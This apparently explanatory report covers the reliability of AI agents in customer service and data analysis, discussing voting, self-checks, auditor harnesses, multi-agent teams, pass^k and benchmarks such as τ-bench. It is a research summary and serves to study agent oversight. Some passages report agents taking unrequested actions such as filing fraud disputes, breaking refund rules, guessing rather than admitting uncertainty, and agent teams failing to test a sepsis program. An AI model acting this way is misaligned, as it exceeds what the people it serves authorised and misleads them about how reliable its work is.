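A second language model that checks the agent's work may make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent reads "revenue" as orders placed when the manager meant invoices paid, another copy of the same model will probably read it that way too. Using another company's model only partly solves this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes, and it did not meaningfully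 outperform its best single member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. It also found more overlap between models that are individually more accurate, so a more accurate checker may be less independent of the agent.

Checks can also introduce errors. If the check that fixes 80% of errors also causes the agent to spoil 1% of correct steps, the success rate falls from 82% to about 50%.

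### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates error correction on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models were asked to write out whole solutions, and their success rate fell to zero soon after the puzzle passed six disks.

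Their system works as follows.

1. **Split the task.** Each move gets its own call to the model. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call.
2. **Vote on each step.** The software asks the same question repeatedly until one answer has three more votes than any other.
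3. **Discard suspicious answers.** Before counting a vote, the software throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

The system completed every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. No call included the long history of earlier moves, so the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed was unlikely to develop.

The mathematics is that of a gambler who plays until they are either ahead or behind by a fixed amount. Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same. If the winner needs a lead of m votes, the correct answer wins a step with probability:

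P(step) = pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

A run of n steps succeeds if the correct answer wins every vote, so P(run) = P(step)ⁿ. Solving for the smallest whole number m that gives a required chance of success s yields:

m = ln(s^(−1/n) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

Each vote increases the correct answer's lead by one with probability p and reduces it by one with probability 1 − p, an average gain of 2p − 1. A step therefore needs about m / (2p − 1) votes. If c is the cost of one answer and v the share of answers that survive the filter, the whole run costs approximately:

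cost ≈ c × n × m / (v × (2p − 1))

For the agent with 2% errors and 50 steps, a lead of three is enough for 99% success. The run then takes about 156 answers instead of 50, if the filter discards none. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a million steps at the same accuracy would need a lead of five. Keeping the cost down requires splitting the task finely. If each answer covered several steps, two answers would agree only if all their steps matched, and the cost would grow exponentially with the number of steps per answer.

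These formulas assume that errors in repeated answers to the same question are independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and it never erred both times on the same step. In the full run, however, a few steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The filter helped mainly with errors shared across answers to the same step. When the researchers accepted long answers and let software repair bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected by chance.

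Voting also fails if the most common answer is wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct and all the incorrect votes go to the same answer, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%.

### Which business steps can go to a vote

Several steps in the refund suit this method. Finding the order number in a rambling message, classifying the customer's complaint and calculating the amount are all small tasks, and each normally has one right answer that software can compare exactly. The vote has to come before the payment, because the customer would receive several refunds if each vote called the payment tool. The harness can ask the model three or more times which refund it proposes, then call the tool once.

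Errors in applying the policy are harder to catch by voting. There are few enough possible decisions to count the votes for each, but if the rules exclude items with "unreasonable wear", the model may misread that phrase the same way every time, and a vote would then make the wrong decision look well supported.

With the revenue question, voting suits the SQL queries in the middle of the task better than the interpretation at the start or the explanation at the end. Two correct queries can differ in every line, so the harness should compare the tables they return instead of their text. This would expose an occasional slip, such as a forgotten filter. But the manager's intended meaning of "revenue" may not be in the data, and voting can't recover it if so. When the agent explains the result, "two wholesale customers stopped ordering" and "wholesale demand fell" may or may not count as the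 same explanation. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, though it would sometimes be wrong.

The puzzle avoids these difficulties because the prompt supplied a winning strategy and every position had a known correct move. The researchers say they tested execution and, apart from promising early trials on multiplying large numbers, left the discovery of plans for future work. A short conventional program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly. Such programs can also handle many business steps that are easy to vote on, such as counting the days since delivery, and a company should use them for those steps. Voting is most useful for small steps that require reading ordinary language but have one right answer.

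### Outside facts and second readings

Some checks compare a model's answers with something the model didn't produce, so they can catch a mistake that the model would make every time. A vote can't catch such a mistake because it only compares the model's answers with one another. A payment tool can reject a refund larger than the amount the customer paid, and a database constraint can block a second refund on the same order. For the revenue question, the harness can require that the regional figures add up to the total in the accounts. Programmers check an agent's code in the same way when they run tests on it.

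But these checks cover only what someone thought to specify. If a customer bought two kettles in separate orders and the agent refunds the wrong order, both checks pass because the amount is valid and the order has no earlier refund.

Asking a model to reread its own work is easier to set up, because nobody has to write a rule or connect another data source. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, a "critic" prompt gives the model the question and a proposed answer, tells it not to assume the answer is right or wrong, and asks it to list any specific errors. Even a careful critic has no new information, so it cannot discover that the sales table lacks the last two days of the quarter if nothing in the text mentions it. In their survey, Chen and colleagues conclude that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without something external to check against.

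Models may fail to correct some of their own errors because of how the harness presents the text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models explicitly rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared to come from an external source than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. Telling a model to distrust itself did not have this effect. Models often worked out the right answer silently but did not correct the wrong claim, which is dangerous in an agent because later steps may still use it. The experiments covered tasks with verifiable answers, so the results may not apply to open-ended judgements, but relabelling the text takes little effort and requires no retraining.

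Better models may not be better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measured how well models notice, locate and correct errors. Weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that strong models rarely make shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the comparison is too narrow to establish a rule for current models.

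### Finding the first wrong step

To repair a long run without starting again, the agent or its checker has to find the root error. If it corrects only the final revenue figure, for example, the next query can still use the wrong intermediate table.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can identify wrong steps in an agent's run. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and 20 models then labelled the same steps. Later steps affected by a mistake also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, agreed with the people on 81.6% of steps, but it identified the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. Models also tended to label steps correct when they were not, so their success on runs that did contain an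 error may well be lower.

A quarter of the traces came from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In these conversations, the first error tended to come late, often when the agent broke a company rule or misunderstood a new request from the customer. Checking only the opening of a conversation would miss many of these errors. Even in successful runs, 8% of the agent's steps were wrong, so some errors are harmless or are repaired in time. But Fan and colleagues point out that an agent using tools often cannot backtrack as it could in a mathematical proof, because it may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

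Newer models still often miss the decisive mistake in a failed run. *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven models on traces of such runs. GPT-5.5 chose the right step in 45% of them, compared with 21% for the best method based on trace structure. In separate tests that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the current generation still missed the decisive step in about half of the runs. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. The results are still well above the 25.5% and 8.8% that *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites from an earlier benchmark of this kind.

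These scores need some caution, because a method can do well by guessing where mistakes usually occur. Some researchers also doubt that every failed run has one decisive step. If an agent chooses a doubtful table and later overlooks an implausible total, either could be called the mistake that ruined the analysis. Failed runs often contain many errors, too. The training data in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) average about 7.5 wrong steps per failed run on command-line tasks and 2.8 on programming tasks.

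All these models were given the finished trace. A check during the run has less evidence, since a bad choice of table may look reasonable until a strange result appears twenty steps later.

### Keeping only verified results

A harness can reduce the need to search for old errors by checking each part of the task before the agent builds on it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task and sets the next piece of work, with criteria for completion. An executor carries it out, starting with an empty conversation history. An auditor then inspects the files, programs or screens to see what has actually changed. The auditor may not modify anything, and if the harness detects that it has, its report cannot mark the work as complete.

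The record changes only when the auditor finds evidence. If the executor reports that it has updated an order, that item stays open until the auditor checks the order. The harness then deletes the executor's history and keeps the audited record, so a mistake in that history is less likely to carry over into the next round.

With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this arrangement raised the share of completed tasks from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with the command line. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, the share rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from completing 7 of 34 long desktop tasks to completing 12, although the two systems compared also differed in how they operated the computer.

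The auditor normally used the same model as the executor, which suggests that a model can usefully check work done by the same model if it can inspect the actual state of the files. The evidence is indirect because the comparison changed several things at once, and some of the improvement probably came from the fresh histories and the manager's record. In one example, the ordinary agent retried an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps, while the new harness recorded the failure and moved on to the evidence still missing.

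Auditing used 19% to 38% of the tokens. Total token use was 2.3 times the baseline on WeaveBench. On Terminal-Bench it was 24% below the baseline, presumably because the agent wasted less work. Ma and colleagues found smaller gains, and some losses, on short analytical tasks. An auditor can reject a wrong calculation but can't give the model an ability it lacks.

### Errors in teams of agents

Many companies divide a task among several agents, as Rakuten does with its five. More agents create more opportunities to catch an error, but also more ways for it to spread. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and tracked how many others adopted it. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. When an agent receives the same claim from several others, it is more likely to adopt it. If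 an agent has a 30% chance of adopting a claim from one other agent, and each repetition counts as a fresh chance, it has a 66% chance of adopting a claim made by three.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent team. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget.

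| Organisation | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, with outputs merged but not compared | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| A coordinator that checks the others' work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| A coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not how many times as often independent agents fail. The study puts the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the completion rates in the table imply almost no difference between a single agent and a team with a coordinator. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification on its own did not significantly predict performance.

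Cross-checking reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%. It didn't raise overall completion much, probably because the messages between agents used up computation that a single agent could use for the task.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator completed 63.1% of tasks and a single agent 34.9%. Different agents could examine company filings, news and operations at the same time, and the coordinator could compare their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the previous one, the single agent completed 56.8%, the coordinated team 28.2% and the independent agents 17.0%. On a benchmark of common office tasks, the best kind of team did only slightly better than a single agent (66.4% against 62.9%). Parts of the revenue question resemble the financial analysis, since different agents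 can examine regions or products separately. A refund is closer to the Minecraft task, and dividing its six steps among six agents would mostly add messages.

In one study, adding agents tended to reduce performance where a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current models exceed that level on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, teams of agents are now worth using less often.

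### Nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can also miss errors because each agent attends only to its own part. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause.

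In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team made up of a manager and eight programmers, with each programmer responsible for one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the other two.

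Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a social psychology term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others in their group. An agent that stays within its assignment is following instructions sensibly, but the harm appears only when the parts run together, and no agent is assigned to check for it there. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five, labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels.

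Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable remedy was for the manager both to name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, and to write a document stating the safety requirements. The lead restored testing and repair. The document hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious.

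The same combination was again the most reliable on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well there, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

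For the revenue question, a comparable arrangement would have one agent recalculate the headline figure from the source tables, with authority to change any other agent's work, and would give the whole team a written definition of revenue. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this kind of task, and all the agents in each of their teams ran on the same model. A lead agent can make sure someone checks the whole analysis, but if it misreads a column the same way as the rest of the team, it will approve the same wrong number.

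## Why average success does not show that a customer-service agent is reliable

Suppose a shop tests two customer-service agents on ten kinds of request, and each succeeds in 90% of its runs. One agent is erratic, with a 90% chance of success on every kind of request. The other is steady, always succeeding on nine kinds and always failing on the tenth, refunds for orders paid for partly by gift card. The agents will cause the shop different problems even though their average success is the same.

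### Success on every attempt

A measure called pass^k brings out the difference. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t, then:

pass^k = average over all tasks of pₜᵏ

The pass^k measure resembles the formula pⁿ for compounding errors, but k counts whole runs, not steps within a run. The erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The steady agent's is 90%, because it always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth.

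The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it reverses the ranking of the two agents. With eight attempts, the erratic agent reaches almost 100%, while the steady agent stays at 90%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several versions of a program and keep the one that works. It overstates an agent's reliability in customer service, because a customer normally gets one decision on a refund.

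The steady agent is easier to manage. The shop can find its weakness by testing each kind of request once, then send gift-card refunds to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent has a 35% chance of passing the same ten tests. Even if it fails one, the shop learns little about which request will fail next, so it has to check everything or accept the errors. Two customers with identical cases may also get different answers, which is hard to defend to a customer or a court.

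The shop gets this advantage only if the failing requests share a visible feature that lets it route them elsewhere. A steady agent also fails the same group of customers every time, and its failure rate doubles if gift-card refunds double after Christmas.

Voting cannot correct the steady agent's mistake, because the agent repeats it each time. But if the erratic agent's errors are independent, accepting an answer only when it leads by three votes cuts that agent's failures from 10% to about 0.14%.

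### The four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) takes its definition of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated it as more than average performance. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

Consistency means an agent behaves similarly when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The measures cover the outcome, the agent's actions and their order, and the resources it uses. Robustness means the agent still works when conditions change, for example when a tool times out, a database changes its date format or a customer words a request differently. The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence is a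 good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety here covers only how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and calculate the share of successful runs, p̂ₜ. The score is:

C = average over all tasks of (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. With enough runs, the erratic agent scores 0.64 and the steady agent scores 1 on every task, including the one it always fails. With only five runs per task, chance agreement raises the erratic agent's average score to about 0.71, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

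The safety score is:

S = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

The second factor is the average severity of the runs in which the agent broke a rule. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that got refunds slightly wrong in 8% of runs, at a severity of 0.25, would score 0.98, the same as an agent that showed customers somebody else's personal data in 2% of runs, at a severity of 1.

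Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare but severe failures. Multiplying frequency by severity can hide them too, so a company should look at each separately. The severity scale also stops at 1, so losing one customer's records can count as much as losing everyone's.

### A simulated customer, policy and database

Much of the evidence on customer-service agents comes from τ-bench (tau-bench) and its successors, developed by Sierra, a company that sells such agents. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following a written instruction about what the customer wants. The agent has to learn what the customer wants through conversation, follow a written company policy, and use tools to look up or change database records.

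According to *CAST* (2026), the simulated retail business has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Seven of the agent's 15 tools can change records, and the 115 tasks include returns, exchanges and changes of address. The airline version has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks.

At the end of the conversation, software compares the database with the state it should be in. The software also checks whether the agent gave the customer required information, such as the price (*Counsel*, 2026). An agent that promises a refund without issuing it therefore fails. But an agent that skips the identity check and then refunds the right order can leave the database in the right state. Someone has to examine the whole trace to find such violations.

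The tests themselves contain errors. The Princeton researchers use only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an audit found problems in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy said it must not cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench still contains impossible tasks after several revisions, and that the benchmark's way of combining scores overestimates some models. The tests also use a language model to simulate the customer, and it may be more patient or explain itself more clearly than a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) used 165 of the tasks to measure how simulated and real customers behave differently.

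When Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always succeeded or always failed at each task, its pass^8 would have been 61%. GPT-4o was therefore more likely to succeed at some tasks than others, but its results on some tasks also varied between attempts. On CRMArena-Pro, Salesforce's 2025 test of sales and service work, leading agents had similar average success rates, about 58% when they received the whole request at once and about 35% when they had to ask for missing details. Both sets of results are from older agents and may not reflect how current ones perform.

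### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks that require web searches, files and calculations. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions.

They then changed the conditions. They reworded the instructions in five ways, adding typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. In other runs, they simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of the calls to tools or other services, though some of these cleared on a retry. They also renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Finally, they used GPT-4o to check the traces for broken rules.

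Over the two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. In the combined results on Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the agents, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability still lags, but by less, if the scores are compared by their distance from perfect. Between the worst and the best agent, the failure rate falls by about three quarters, and the distance to perfect reliability falls by more than half.

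At the end of November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from that spring, so the study has no results for the models that companies began to adopt in the autumn. The three spring models were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. A high score doesn't mean an agent is accurate. The least accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.80 because it usually fails in all five attempts. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order. Order can matter a great deal in a refund, since an identity check is of little use after the payment. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

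These consistency scores replace lower ones that still circulate. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post about the first version of the study, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The study's first version used a faulty formula that scored a task zero whenever its runs had different outcomes, even if four out of five succeeded. Outside readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. They also blocked several ways agents could find the answers to GAIA tasks. The overall trend held after both corrections.

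Agents coped well with technical faults and changed data formats, but rewording the task affected some models much more than others. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's limited set of tools limits the harm a misreading can do, whereas on the open web a misreading can send the agent on an entirely different search. By this reasoning, a refund agent with a few narrow tools should handle carelessly worded requests better than a general assistant.

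Recent models broke far fewer rules in the airline tasks, and most of the violations were of low or medium severity. For every model, the most common violations involved money: refunding more than the customer had paid, granting the wrong credit or charging the wrong amount. A payment tool that rejects refunds above the purchase price would prevent only some of these errors.

The violation rates are only rough estimates. GPT-4o, now an old model, judged both whether an agent had broken a rule and how serious the violation was. The researchers left it to future work to compare such judgements with people's. The airline set is also so small that each task accounts for almost 4% of the result.

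### Newer and harder tests

The later versions of τ-bench show how much a success rate depends on the job. τ²-Bench Telecom simulates technical support for mobile phones, in which the agent must guide customers through steps on their own devices. In Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing firm, the best score is 99.1% and small models are among the leaders, so the test can no longer be used to distinguish good agents from one another.

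In 2026 Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, which corrects faulty tasks and adds tests of spoken conversation and of work with large collections of company documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes the document test, set in a fictional bank with 698 documents on products, fees and internal procedures. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one example, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to find both policies, notice that they affect each other, act in the right order and refuse a later demand that contradicts the rules.

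The best model completed 25.5% of these tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Even agents that received the right documents at the start completed only about 40%, so finding the documents was not the only difficulty. By early December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%, and two other models scored just over 50%. None of the three comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose newest models may not have been tested.

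Agents also succeed less often in spoken conversation. Sierra's *τ-voice* gives voice agents the same tasks as text agents. The best voice agent completed 30% of them in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. A shop satisfied with its chat agent should therefore test the phone version separately.

An agent can also have the highest average score without being the most consistent. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, which tests analytics agents, Inkling 2 Small has the highest average, but GPT-6.2 Astra solves the most tasks on all five attempts.

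### Whether an agent knows when to escalate

An agent escalates when it decides to stop and hand a matter to a person. If agents escalated exactly the cases they would get wrong, a 10% failure rate would mean some extra work for staff but few wrong refunds.

Rules require some escalations, such as transferring any customer who reports a medical emergency. Sierra found that strong agents are better at following such rules. When customers grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents again for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models stuck to their original plan. Many models also took extra steps without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when asked to replace a card.

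Escalating because of doubt is harder, since no rule can list every case that an agent will misinterpret. The agent has to estimate which of its decisions are likely to be wrong. Researchers measure two aspects of this ability. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Princeton's *Methodology* measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance.

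Escalation depends on discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. If it succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but nobody can use the number to choose cases for review. If it reports 70% whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong, its calibration is poor, but escalating every case below 65% would catch all the errors and nothing else.

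Calibration has clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination has improved somewhat on the airline tasks but has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. All the agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks, and only the confidence scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped much in picking out correct runs. On Princeton's dashboard, combined discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the agent with the highest accuracy (80%) has the lowest discrimination.

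Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong, and staff can review 200 of them. Reviewing 200 at random would catch about 20 errors. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong cases, reviewing the 200 in which the agent was least confident would catch about 24 errors at a discrimination score of 0.54. At 0.75, the best score, it would catch about 50, and the other half of the wrong refunds would go unreviewed.

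Rabanser and colleagues also waited until the agent had finished before asking how confident it was. In a real shop, the payment would already have gone through, so the harness would have to prompt the agent before the payment, and the answers might be different. There are other methods, such as having a separate model judge the trace, but the researchers chose self-assessment because any company that uses a commercial model can use it.

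Another weakness is that the overall predictability score can rise simply because accuracy does. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reports its true success rate p as its confidence, and cannot tell which runs failed, scores 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.76 at 60% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. Part of the measured gain in reliability may therefore be a side effect of higher accuracy.

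Separate evidence comes from tests of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, though it is easier to understand as a guessing rate. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort. The effort setting also affects the rate, which was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

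A model that guesses often can still answer the most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered, so it guesses on about 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A hypothetical model that answers 60% correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest would be wrong on fewer than 2% of all questions but would leave 38% for staff. A company that switched from Fable to this model would hand staff almost three extra questions for every wrong answer it avoided. The switch would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs the company more than having staff handle those extra questions.

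These questions test what a model remembers, whereas a service agent can look up the order and the policy. The rates therefore don't measure how often an agent would invent a refund rule when the documents don't cover a case. They do show that developers can produce capable models that usually admit when they don't know an answer, and that some of the most accurate models often fail to admit it.

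### Whether higher accuracy makes the gap unimportant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that inconsistency still matters because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests. They accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but say that high-stakes autonomous work would require between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

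The arithmetic partly supports the objection:

| Average success | pass^8, erratic agent | pass^8, steady agent | Failures in 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 92% | 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 10 |

Whether an agent is erratic or steady matters a great deal at 90% average success but very little at 99.9%, where a shop that limits each refund could probably absorb the losses from ten failures. High accuracy may therefore solve most of the problem for simple, well-defined requests. Agents already score above 99% on the telecom test, so it is no longer true everywhere that they are far from perfect.

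An average success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. The best agents score 99% in simulated telecom support and about 51% in simulated banking, although both jobs consist of answering customers and using tools. A company that adds products, policies or a telephone line may move its agent from conditions like the telecom test to conditions like the banking test, and the earlier average would not show that performance could fall.

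In Sierra's banking results, average success rose by about half between the best model of March 2026 and GPT-5.5, from 25.5% to 37.4%. Pass^4 more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. Repeated success grew faster than average success, contrary to the general pattern in the Princeton study. However, the later agents also had a wider choice of search tools. GPT-5.5 would still fail at least once in four attempts on about four in five tasks.

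A higher average success rate also does not limit the damage from the remaining failures. At ten failures per 10,000 customers, an agent that wrongly refunds kettles costs a shop a few hundred euros, while an agent that wrongly closes bank accounts may leave ten people without access to their money.

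## Wrong answers that look right in data analysis

Data analysis is especially prone to silent errors, which are wrong results that look plausible and come with no error message, because people ask an analytics agent for numbers they don't already know. A customer may well complain if a service agent refunds the wrong amount, but a manager is less likely to notice a wrong revenue figure.

A database runs any valid SQL query that names existing tables and columns, even if the query doesn't answer the user's question. If the user asks for total revenue and the agent adds up a table that covers only online orders, the database returns the online total without an error. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) saw leading models pick the wrong table when a question mentioned only "sales". The models also added up daily counts of the same stock,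 which made the inventory figure about 1,000 times too large.

A manager who knows the business would question that inventory, but other silent errors are tiny. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) describes a question about the average fee on a €50 credit payment. The correct answer was 0.352294, but two versions of an agent answered 0.353053. Both left out the rules with an empty field, which in the company's fee table means that the rule applies to every kind of payment.

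Silent errors can also be more common than visible ones. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs that scored zero on three data-analysis benchmarks. The agent, DS-STAR, repeatedly checked its own plans and results, yet 405 of the runs (70%) delivered a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no problem. In another example, an agent had to put two top-five lists side by side. It didn't specify which rows belonged together, so the software paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

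Zhou and colleagues point out that even an error message often reflects a late symptom and gives little evidence of which earlier step was wrong. *Never the Number* (2026) concludes that a system that answers queries correctly 85% of the time is unusable without supervision, because nothing identifies the wrong 15%. That may be too strict for a rough first look at the data, but it is hard to dispute for figures that go straight into a decision.

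### Five places where an analysis can go wrong

The revenue question from the first section ("Why did revenue fall last quarter?") can go wrong in at least five places.

| Place | Possible error | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The agent counts orders placed, but the manager meant invoices paid | Both are ordinary meanings of "revenue" |
| Source | It uses a table that covers online sales only | The table has a revenue column and recent data |
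| Query | It links orders to parcels, so an order sent in two parcels counts twice | The query runs and the total looks reasonable |
| Method | It compares totals without splitting them into the number and size of orders | The totals are correct |
| Inference | It blames a price rise because revenue fell soon afterwards | The dates really do match |

Errors in the question, source or query usually produce a wrong number, which someone could in principle check against the accounts. Errors of method and inference can occur even when every number is right, so that check would miss them. Rerunning the query wouldn't reveal most of these errors, because the query does exactly what the agent intended.

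### The Thumbtack study

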